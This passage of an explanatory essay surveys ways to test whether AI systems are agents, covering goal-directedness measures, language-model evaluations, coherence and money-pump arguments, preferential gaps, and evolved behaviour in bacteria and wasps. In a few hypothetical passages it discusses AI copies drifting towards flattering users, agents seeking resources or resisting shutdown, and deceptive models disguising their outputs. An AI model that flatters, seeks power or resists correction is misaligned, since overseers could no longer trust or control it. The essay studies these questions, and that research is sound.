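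Applying the measure to a commercial product would be difficult. Testers must be able to try different behaviours in the product's environment, and the calculation may be too large to carry out. Testers must also choose which outcomes to consider. If they consider only the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because there is always some goal that requires exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But if testers leave out an outcome that the system is secretly pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

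### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. Some of their objections vary the mouse example in odd ways. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a search as any other. If the mouse is looking for a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, every move is equally good. These cases are a limited problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Zero seems right for a mouse that cannot fail, since its success is no evidence that it was trying.

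Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that reliably runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. All these goals would lead to the same behaviour in the original grid, and the measure can distinguish them only if someone tests the mouse in situations where they lead to different actions. Such situations are easy to invent for a mouse, but a general-purpose AI system has so many possible goals that testers are bound to miss some, perhaps including the ones that matter most.

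They add that the standard calculation assumes there is only one agent. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit because most AI products deal with people who react to them. It may be less serious for a developer who tests a product against simulated users whose behaviour doesn't change.

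The table compares what the three tests require and what they return.

| Test | What the analyst must supply | Result | Has the paper run it on a large language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and actions, possible device rules, candidate goals and starting probabilities | The probability that the system is an agent | No, only on paths in a small grid |
| Kenton and colleagues | A list of variables, divided into mechanisms and events, and the ability to change each mechanism | Yes or no | No, only on worked examples |
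| MacDermott and colleagues | The outcomes to look at, one or more candidate goals, and the ability to try other behaviours in the environment | A degree, from zero upwards | No, only on programs in a small grid |

### Measurements on language models

Researchers have since measured goal-directedness in language models, using simpler methods. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from the observation that failing at a task may mean either that a model cannot do it or that it isn't making full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses what it can do:

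GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose that picking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high, and that a model can measure blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower if it tries. If it builds a 17.4 cm tower, its score is (17.4 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean it did as well as its abilities allow, even if a more skilful model could have built a higher tower.

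Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted four tasks with three, four or five blocks. In the first, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with random errors. It could measure as often as it liked and average the results. In the second, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The third task added the actual building, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all of these. Each model attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

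The researchers tested each skill separately to find out what the models were capable of. For example, they asked a model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task by a model that made errors of that size but otherwise chose the best blocks.

Most of the models fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the wrong towers. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

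The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly also on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Long conversations don't fully explain the low scores, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. But the models may also have learned in training to keep their answers short, in which case a low score could reflect a competing goal and not a weak one. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal stated in the prompt, and ran the experiments in March and April 2025 on models that are now several generations old.

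The score also cannot separate agents from non-agents on its own. A thermostat uses all the ability it has, so it would presumably get the highest score for keeping a room warm. The score measures how fully a system uses its abilities on a task, which is useful to know about a system that one already considers an agent.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked the model to find its way to a goal square in grids drawn as text. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids per combination, or 3,000 attempts in all. It chose good moves less often as the grids became larger and more crowded. Rotating or reflecting a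 grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the goal and not to familiar patterns.

They then added objects that looked like goals. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Over 97% of its moves were still optimal, but 75% of the others were towards the key. In another set of grids, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). A goal can therefore predict nearly everything a model does without accounting for its regular attraction to something else.

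Researchers trained small programs called probes to read information from the model's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal states held less information about the wider map and more about the next move. Its actions were broadly consistent with its own map. Testers could use such a map to distinguish a model that is pursuing the goal but is mistaken about where it is from one that isn't pursuing the goal. However, a probe can only show that the information is present. To find out whether the model relies on it, researchers would have to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

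*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring a model's agency from its internal representations and adjusting it by altering them. It divides agency into three dimensions and describes "agency sliders" that would raise or lower each one. The argument for this approach is that a deceptive model can disguise its output more easily than its internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that looking inside a model avoids some problems with behavioural tests, but they point out that researchers have to train their probes on familiar examples of goal-directed systems and hope that the probes work on others. People must therefore agree on some clear cases of agency before they can build a probe, so its results may reflect their initial assumptions.

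### What the tests imply for the seven cases

None of the three papers computed a result for any of the seven test cases. Where a paper discusses a case in words, the table marks the verdict "argued". The other verdicts are inferences from how the test works.

| System | Agent or device? (Orseau and colleagues) | Adapts if its actions have different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | How well does a goal predict its actions? (MacDermott and colleagues) |
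|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline (argued) | No, unless one includes its designers (argued) | Very well, for room temperature |
| Translation service | Possibly an agent, if "translate well" is a candidate goal | No, unless one includes its training | Hardly at all, for anything beyond its text |
| Bacterium | Borderline | Probably not, unless one includes evolution | Fairly well, for reaching food |
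| Chess engine | Agent (argued for AlphaGo's policy network) | Yes, if it can take account of new rules | Very well, for winning |
| Chatbot | Depends on the candidate goals | Depends on what it can learn from the conversation | Depends on which effects on the user one measures |
| Coding agent | Agent, while it has a task | Probably yes | Well, for passing the tests |
| Share-price maximiser | Agent | Yes | Very well, if someone measures the share price |

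The translation service is the hardest case for the first test. Like AlphaGo's policy network, a neural translator is easier to describe by what it achieves than by its billions of weights. The test could therefore classify it as an agent, although it is Drexler's standard example of a service. An analyst could avoid this by leaving "translate well" off the list of goals, but only by deciding beforehand that the translator is not an agent.

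The third test has a similar problem with the thermostat. If the thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm, the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature predicts every switch, so the thermostat scores 0.693 nats per decision, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese. The second test avoids both results, but to use it on a chatbot, developers would have to change how the world responds to the chatbot and make sure the chatbot could notice the change.

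All three tests also fail to separate systems with narrow goals from those with broad ones, the distinction McCluskey cared about most. A chess engine can pass as easily as a system that tries to control a market. Developers might get closer to his distinction by applying MacDermott and colleagues' measure to outcomes outside a product's assigned task, such as how much money, computing power or access it gains. A translation service should score close to zero on all of these, while a system with broad goals should score above zero on several, at least in tests where gaining such resources would help it.

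## Whether maximising utility sets agents apart

Long before anyone proposed these tests, economists defined an agent as a chooser whose decisions maximise expected utility. If this criterion worked, developers would have a clear line, backed by a theorem, because a system's choices either fit one consistent scale of value or they don't.

### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out their four conditions, or axioms:

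- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** A chooser who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, the chooser would give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z, provided the chance of Z was small enough.
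- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the chooser prefers.

They proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when someone can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

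Suppose a traveller likes a beach holiday best, then a city break, then staying at home. Let the beach have a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain city break and a gamble with a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of home, then the city break has a utility of 0.6. These utilities also imply preferences between options the traveller has never faced. An 80% chance of the city break, otherwise home, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the traveller must prefer a 50% chance of the beach, otherwise home, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The traveller doesn't need to calculate anything, because the utilities only summarise a pattern of preferences.

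### A money pump

The usual reason to expect capable systems to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave a system worse off. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay £10 to swap a painting for one they like better. The collector starts with A and £100, and a dealer makes three offers.

| Trade | Collector gives | Collector receives | Money left |
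|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and £10 | C | £90 |
| 2 | C and £10 | B | £80 |
| 3 | B and £10 | A | £70 |

The collector has paid £30 to get back the painting they started with, and the dealer can begin again.

A collector who saw all three offers coming would keep C at the second offer, because taking B would lead to the third trade and back to A, which they like less than C. This simple pump therefore works only on short-sighted choosers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires a pump to work even on someone who knows in advance what decisions they will face. He offers such an argument for each of the four axioms.

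Safety researchers have used money-pump arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. Levine describes a version based on selection, in which agents that pay for trades that only return them to what they started with lose out to their rivals. Competition may therefore favour agents that act as if they maximised something, whether or not anyone designed them to. Many writers have added that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off, but this further step is questionable.

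### Why every system passes

In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, as long as the function can depend on a whole history of observations and actions. One can always define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

and add up the result over time. Consider a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, so that all it does is twitch. In three seconds it twitches left, right and left, which earns 3 points. A robot that departed from this sequence at any step would earn at most 2. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, and if it breaks down in the fourth second, one can award a point for breaking down at exactly that moment.

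The collector's choices can count as consistent for the same reason. Someone who values whole histories might like one in which they pay £30 to see three paintings and end up with the first. No history repeats, so a system judged on whole histories never faces the same choice twice, and its choices can never contradict each other. The axioms rule out hardly any behaviour unless someone first decides which outcomes count as the same.

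Drexler raises a similar objection in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He notes that the axioms admit a system that never acts, one that values all outcomes equally, and one that acts only once, since a single choice cannot be inconsistent. A fixed function such as a translator cannot violate them either, however much knowledge it uses. Nearly everything on the safe side of his distinction therefore meets the economist's condition for being an agent.

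Defenders of the original argument reply that it was not about such strange preferences. Developers usually train AI systems by scoring results, and a system that ran in circles would score badly, so training should remove any preference for circular histories. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues that coherence pushes systems towards goals. These replies may be right about how AI will develop, though *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) doubts in a footnote that optimisation would leave only expected utility maximisers. But the replies depend on an extra premise, that training makes outcomes matter to the system. Most of the evidence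 for agency then comes from facts about training, and very little from the theorem.

### Systems made of rational agents

Drexler also argued that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. This doesn't contradict Shah, who was discussing utility over histories, because Drexler's claim is about outcomes. Suppose three services vote on which of three plans a company should adopt. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group's preferences are therefore cyclic, like the collector's, and a dealer could repeatedly take money from it, although the same scheme wouldn't work on any member alone.

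Drexler concludes that it would be strange to expect a set of services to collapse naturally into a single maximiser, and he gives two general reasons. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

Some groups do behave like one, however. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution would not change. Treating the countries as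 agents reduced the error by 88.6% when countries took the median vote, and by 95.0% when they used a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. It increased the error by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone.

The citizens were rational in all three cases, so the rules that connected them determined whether the country resembled an agent. Drexler's claim that a collection of rational services need not be an agent still holds, but developers cannot assume that such a collection isn't one. Jørgensen and colleagues also analyse a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will score highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. They prove that the pair maximises reward in a simple one-step case, although neither part does so alone.

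They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never adapt to changes elsewhere cannot form an agent that does. This supports Drexler's view that fixed functions cannot collude. But it offers limited reassurance, because a planning program built from fixed models would also count as a non-agent, even though it chooses actions based on their predicted results.

### Repairing the criterion

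The obvious fix is to let utility depend only on outcomes in the world, such as which painting the collector owns and how much money is left. The collector then no longer counts as maximising utility, which is the right result. Once the relevant outcomes are specified, economists can test whether a finite record of choices is consistent with maximising utility. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat to evaluate language models this way.

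For example, a shopper has £10 to spend each day. On Monday tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and the shopper buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four of tea and two of coffee. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only £8, leaving £2 for more of either. No utility function on which more is always better can fit both purchases. The shopper scores 0.8 on a standard index of consistency, where 1 is fully consistent, because the rejected basket cost 80% of the budget.

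This version can tell consistent choices from inconsistent ones, but it still does not pick out agents. Andrews cites experiments from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on such tasks and outscored human subjects in comparable experiments. Those experiments used only two goods and fairly few budgets, but a criterion on which an early chatbot scores higher than people is not measuring agency. The restriction to outcomes also excludes too much, since a person who wants to climb a mountain on foot cares about how they reach the top as well as the view from it. And this version counts the twitching robot as an agent unless one also forbids indifference, because a robot that values all outcomes equally maximises utility whatever it does.

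Another fix is to require a simple utility function. The function that fits an hour of random twitching, at one twitch a second, has to list 3,600 movements, so it is as long as the record it explains. That seems a good reason to reject it as contrived. But if the robot always twitched left, the function "one point for each twitch to the left" would be very short, and the robot would pass. Such simple behaviour can come from a simple mechanism just as easily as from a simple goal. A strict limit on length might also exclude humans, because our values are complicated.

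The most promising fix is to require the utility function to predict behaviour beyond what was used to construct it. A function fitted to one hour of random twitching can't predict the next hour. The robot that always twitches left might want to twitch as much as possible, or it might just be a motor running on a fixed signal. Both explanations fit every twitch so far, but they predict different responses when someone tries to unplug it. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would protect its power cable, because it can't twitch without power, while a motor running on a fixed signal would let the person pull the plug.

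Jørgensen and colleagues build a weak form of this requirement into their definition. They call an agent non-trivial only if it follows different rules in at least two circumstances, because a constant utility function makes no false predictions about a system but no useful ones either. MacDermott and colleagues use a graded version of the requirement, which scores how much a goal improves predictions.

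Prediction has a limit of its own, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. Levine discusses an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which will work. Suppose the agent believes that the first treatment cures 90% of patients who have the condition and 30% of those who do not, while the second cures 50% of everyone. If a fraction α of patients have the condition, the treatments are equally good when

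0.9α + 0.3(1 − α) = 0.5

which gives α = 1/3. An observer who varies α and sees the agent switch treatments at 1/3 can learn something about its beliefs, but only by assuming that it wants to cure patients. An agent that thinks the second treatment cures 60%, and also dislikes its side effects as much as a ten-point drop in cures, would switch at the same place.

Observers who know an agent's goal can learn a great deal from its behaviour. Levine explains a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that if an agent chooses well under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its goal. When observers know neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs, many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour.

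### Agents that break the axioms

The criterion also fails in the opposite direction, because people are agents and routinely violate it. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that these violations are systematic. For instance, many people prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires

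u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), the opposite of the second choice. Someone who makes both choices violates independence but is clearly trying to get money each time. Biologists have found circular preferences in honeybees and grey jays choosing food, and people still take the animals to be trying to get food.

Language models also violate the axioms, and how often depends on their settings. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on all four axioms. Models that reasoned in text before answering complied more consistently than those that did not. The researchers also prompted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to feel particular emotions. Even mild fear stopped it from gambling entirely, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly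 coherent within each of two conversations while apparently maximising something different in each. For this reason, Andrews suggests fixing a role for the model and testing its consistency within that role.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to compare 500 described outcomes and found that larger models' choices contained fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. This is evidence that capable models develop orderly preferences over descriptions of the world, but a model that ranks outcomes when asked may do nothing to bring them about.

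### Preferences with gaps

People also violate completeness, which may look less like a mistake than their other violations. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

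A money pump seems to work against such people too. Someone who owns the egg might swap it for the album, since they do not prefer the egg. They might then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since they do not prefer the album to that either, and end up with less than they started with. Thornley replies that nothing forces them to make both trades. They can adopt a policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Given some assumptions about foresight and consistency, this policy protects them from every money pump aimed at people with incomplete preferences, and it never requires them to act against a preference. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not work against people whose preferences are incomplete.

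John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps nevertheless tend to close. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a pair of people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Leaving out the toppings they agree about, their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can both gain by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the probabilities so that they eat anchovy as often as before, and the only overall change is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. If that happens on 10 evenings in 100, each gains 0.1 units of utility per evening on average.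 Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them in until it becomes an ordinary utility maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument with several open problems, including that David and John must expect the same offers.

The argument also depends on the veto rule, which makes the pair pass up gains that a better rule would capture. Petersen proposes a better rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, under which the agent looks ahead at the available plans and avoids any that it ranks below another available plan or below one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that plans this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

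A remaining worry is that such an agent would gradually come to act as if it had no gaps. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this does not mean that it preferred the hay. For agents that cannot foresee what choices they will face, Petersen proves limits on how many gaps can close in practice, and shows that no gaps close if no new options appear.

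Some critics reply, more practically, that anyone who can build a capable agent with preferential gaps can build an equally capable one without them, and that the one without gaps will often be simpler. That may be a good prediction of what companies will build, but a system with gaps would be no less an agent, and safety researchers have a reason to build one. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI that lets people switch it off. A rule that defined agents as expected utility maximisers would exempt this system, however capable it was and however actively it pursued its task. Beard's doubts about an ideal agent also rested partly on the possibility of such gaps.

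### The part worth keeping

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) reports broad agreement that agency is about more than maximising expected utility. The full set of axioms is the wrong place to draw a line, because it would count the twitching robot as an agent and exclude people. A more modest criterion is still defensible. A system is behaving as an agent if a preference over outcomes, stated in advance, predicts how it will act when circumstances change, even if the preference has gaps and the system makes mistakes.

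Utility theory is still useful for describing what an agent's goals cover. McCluskey wrote of developers switching to "broad utility functions". In those terms, a goal is narrow if most of the world makes no difference to the system's utility. A translation service's utility depends only on the text, so the service should be indifferent to whether its owner has ten servers or a thousand. Almost anything might affect the share-price maximiser's utility.

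Developers could look for such indifference by offering trade-offs. For example, they might let a coding agent choose between finishing a repair properly and finishing it slightly less well but keeping its access to the company's network afterwards. A system that cares only about the repair should never give up any quality for the access. One that repeatedly does so is behaving as if it values the access, and the amount of quality it gives up roughly indicates how much. As with the two treatments, though, the developers would also have to check what the system believes, since it might want the access only because it expects the repair to need more work.

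## Where reactive behaviour shaped by evolution falls

Drexler denied that there is a bright line between rational maximising and the reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. The expected utility maximiser is at one end of the range he had in mind. At the other end are organisms that find food and build nests because the same reactions worked for their ancestors. Many of these organisms look as if they have goals. Biologists have examined a few closely enough to explain why, and AI researchers have begun to do the same with trained neural networks.

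### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating six to eight thin filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, leaving it facing a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres per second, and in thin liquid its direction changes by an average of 68 degrees between runs.

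The cell can't steer towards food, but it can change how soon it tumbles. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises during a run, the cell tumbles later, so runs in a good direction last longer. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 30 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes 2.7 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for two tumbles, and brings the cell 45 − 30 = 15 micrometres closer. The cell therefore drifts towards the food at about 5.6 micrometres per second, even though each new direction is random.

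To detect a rise, the cell compares the average concentration over the past second with the average over the three seconds or so before it. If the earlier average was 11 units and the latest is 13, the difference is positive and the cell delays its next tumble. A steady concentration gives a difference of zero, whether it is 10 units or 1,000. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* simulates cells with a memory of about four seconds and no direct response to absolute concentration. A much longer memory would probably help little, because random collisions with water molecules can turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

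*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* identifies this short-term memory as small chemical tags, called methyl groups, on the cell's receptors. When an attractant binds to a receptor, the cell produces less of the signal that makes it tumble. Enzymes then change the number of tags on the receptor, which brings the signal back to its usual level. Because this change is slow, the tags reflect the attractant concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now.

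The cell compares the present only with the past. Nothing in this mechanism represents where the cell will be in ten seconds or what it will find there, so the cell is a reactive system even though it has a memory.

### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

The standard example of mindless animal behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again instead of pulling the cricket straight in, even when this is repeated forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Dennett used the story for decades.

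Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the routine forty times, but when he tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, the wasps caught on after a few attempts. Later observers also got varied results.

| Observer | Wasp | What happened when the prey kept moving |
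|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times, but wasps in another colony soon dragged the cricket straight in |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | An American *Sphex* | She broke the routine after four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp changed her behaviour |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
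| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers, a species of *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey in, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 stopped for other reasons |

The popular version probably came from a book that reported Fabre's result and the Peckhams' in the same paragraph, but the engineer who retold the story in 1963 left out the Peckhams'.

The repeated visits may also serve a purpose. Some wasps use the burrow to turn round so they can grip the prey and pull it in backwards. Jane Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow. Wasps that repeat this step may also be flexible in other tasks. Baerends found that an *Ammophila* with several nests inspects each one, then adjusts how many caterpillars she brings to suit the size of the larva and the remaining food. She still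 does so later that day, and even the next day. One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times as she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it with her legs while she turned.

Keijzer suggests that the story is catchy partly because it plays on people's automatic sense of what is and isn't an agent. The wasp seems thoughtful until an experimenter moves the cricket, and then she seems like a machine. Developers who rely on intuition to recognise agents could be misled in the same way. A coding agent that runs the same failing command forty times may seem as mechanical as Fabre's wasp but still plan well on other tasks.

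### Executing an adaptation

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier organisms leave descendants. To maximise fitness, a wasp would have to work out which of her possible actions would leave the most descendants and choose that one. Instead, she follows routines that usually had this effect in the past.

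When circumstances change, behaviour shaped by evolution can differ from behaviour that pursues fitness. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can barely metabolise. A bacterium that pursued fitness, or even just nourishment, would learn to ignore them. Similarly, humans use contraception, although our sexual desires evolved because they led to children.

Organisms shaped by selection can still be agents, because the ability to plan can itself be an adaptation. A person who uses contraception is pursuing a goal, even though selection favours traits that increase reproduction. The wasp on the slope may have been trying to get the caterpillar into her burrow without knowing what purpose this served. What selection favoured is therefore a poor guide to what an organism is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything.

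However, the bacterium differs from things that merely end up somewhere predictable, because natural selection shaped it. A bubble in boiling water rises as reliably as a bacterium finds sugar, but not because earlier bubbles that rose had more offspring. The bacterium has parts that exist because of what they do for it, which is a reason to say its behaviour has a function. But having a function isn't enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function too.

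### Tropisms without a will

Drexler thinks people often imagine AI systems as more like organisms than they need to be. His report contrasts the two in a table, part of which appears here in simpler words.

| | Evolved organisms | Engineered AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new abilities come from | Small evolutionary changes | Research and development |
| What they must be able to do | Everything that life requires | Their particular task |
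| How success is measured | Reproduction | Usefulness for a purpose |
| Whether they must exist continuously | Yes | Optional |
| Whether they must pursue goals in the world | Yes | Optional |

He accepts that AI systems could show all the drives that worry Bostrom, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. But he expects them to arise as tropisms, a word biologists use for built-in tendencies such as a plant's turning towards light. Self-driving cars avoid crashing because nobody wants a car that crashes, and missiles are an exception because people want them to destroy themselves. People tend not to delete software that does useful work without disrupting its own operation. AI systems typically gain resources by providing services that people will pay for, though theft and fraud would also work. Technology improves because many separate teams compete, each on a limited research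 task. None of these results requires a system to plan it.

He compares calling such tendencies a will to saying that an ecosystem or the world economy has a will, which may be a useful perspective but is not literally true. He also rejects the idea that a collection of services would turn itself into an agent to serve these drives better, because that assumes it is already an agent.

The distinction predicts different behaviour when something gets in the way. If a curtain is closed, a plant that grows towards the window just grows in whatever direction its cells respond to, while an agent that wanted light would look for a way to open the curtain. Like the plant, a program that survives because customers like it would do nothing to stop a customer from deleting it. This is an advantage for safety, but it is less reassuring about the economy as a whole, because companies and governments do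 plan, and AI services may carry out their plans.

Tropisms can also become more elaborate. Drexler suggests studying how evolutionary pressures could produce "perverse strategic behavior in nominally non-agent-like systems". He also points out that learning algorithms already compete in a kind of evolution, since developers keep, modify or discard them depending on whether they approve of the results. Suppose that 1% of the copies of a writing service flatter their users, and that at every update, companies are 10% more likely to keep the copies that flatter than the others. After 49 updates, most copies will flatter, even if no copy wants approval and no developer chose flattery. If selection then favoured copies that flattered only the users who decide on renewals, the result would look like strategy.

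### Whose adaptation counts

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. If a chemical that used to signal food came to signal poison, an individual bacterium would keep swimming towards it. Over many generations, though, mutants that ignored the chemical would leave more descendants, and the population would come to avoid it. The bacterium therefore passes the test only when it is considered together with its evolution.

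Biologists can watch selection make such adjustments. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* reports that evolution in the laboratory partly repaired the food-finding system of bacteria that lacked some of its components. Biologists use the word "adaptation" both for evolutionary changes like these and for the chemical changes that return a cell's tumbling to its normal rate. The chemical changes adjust the cell's sensitivity within seconds, but they don't alter the rule that it tumbles less when the concentration rises.

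The result of the test depends on how much time the experimenter allows. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about the changed ice before they judge it, so a system doesn't have to foresee the new effects to pass. If the experimenter allows an hour, some of Fabre's wasps adapt and others don't. Over a thousand generations, almost any organism belongs to a lineage that adapts. To use the test, developers would have to set the period in advance and decide what counts as the same system at the end of it.

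Drexler's account of reinforcement learning helps with the second decision. He separates the developers of a training system, the training system itself, and the product it trains, and argues that each has its own implicit goals. Developers want a good algorithm. The training system improves the product by running copies of it, but its goal isn't to collect their rewards, and running them uses resources. The product need not be an agent. For example, researchers have used reinforcement learning to design neural networks.

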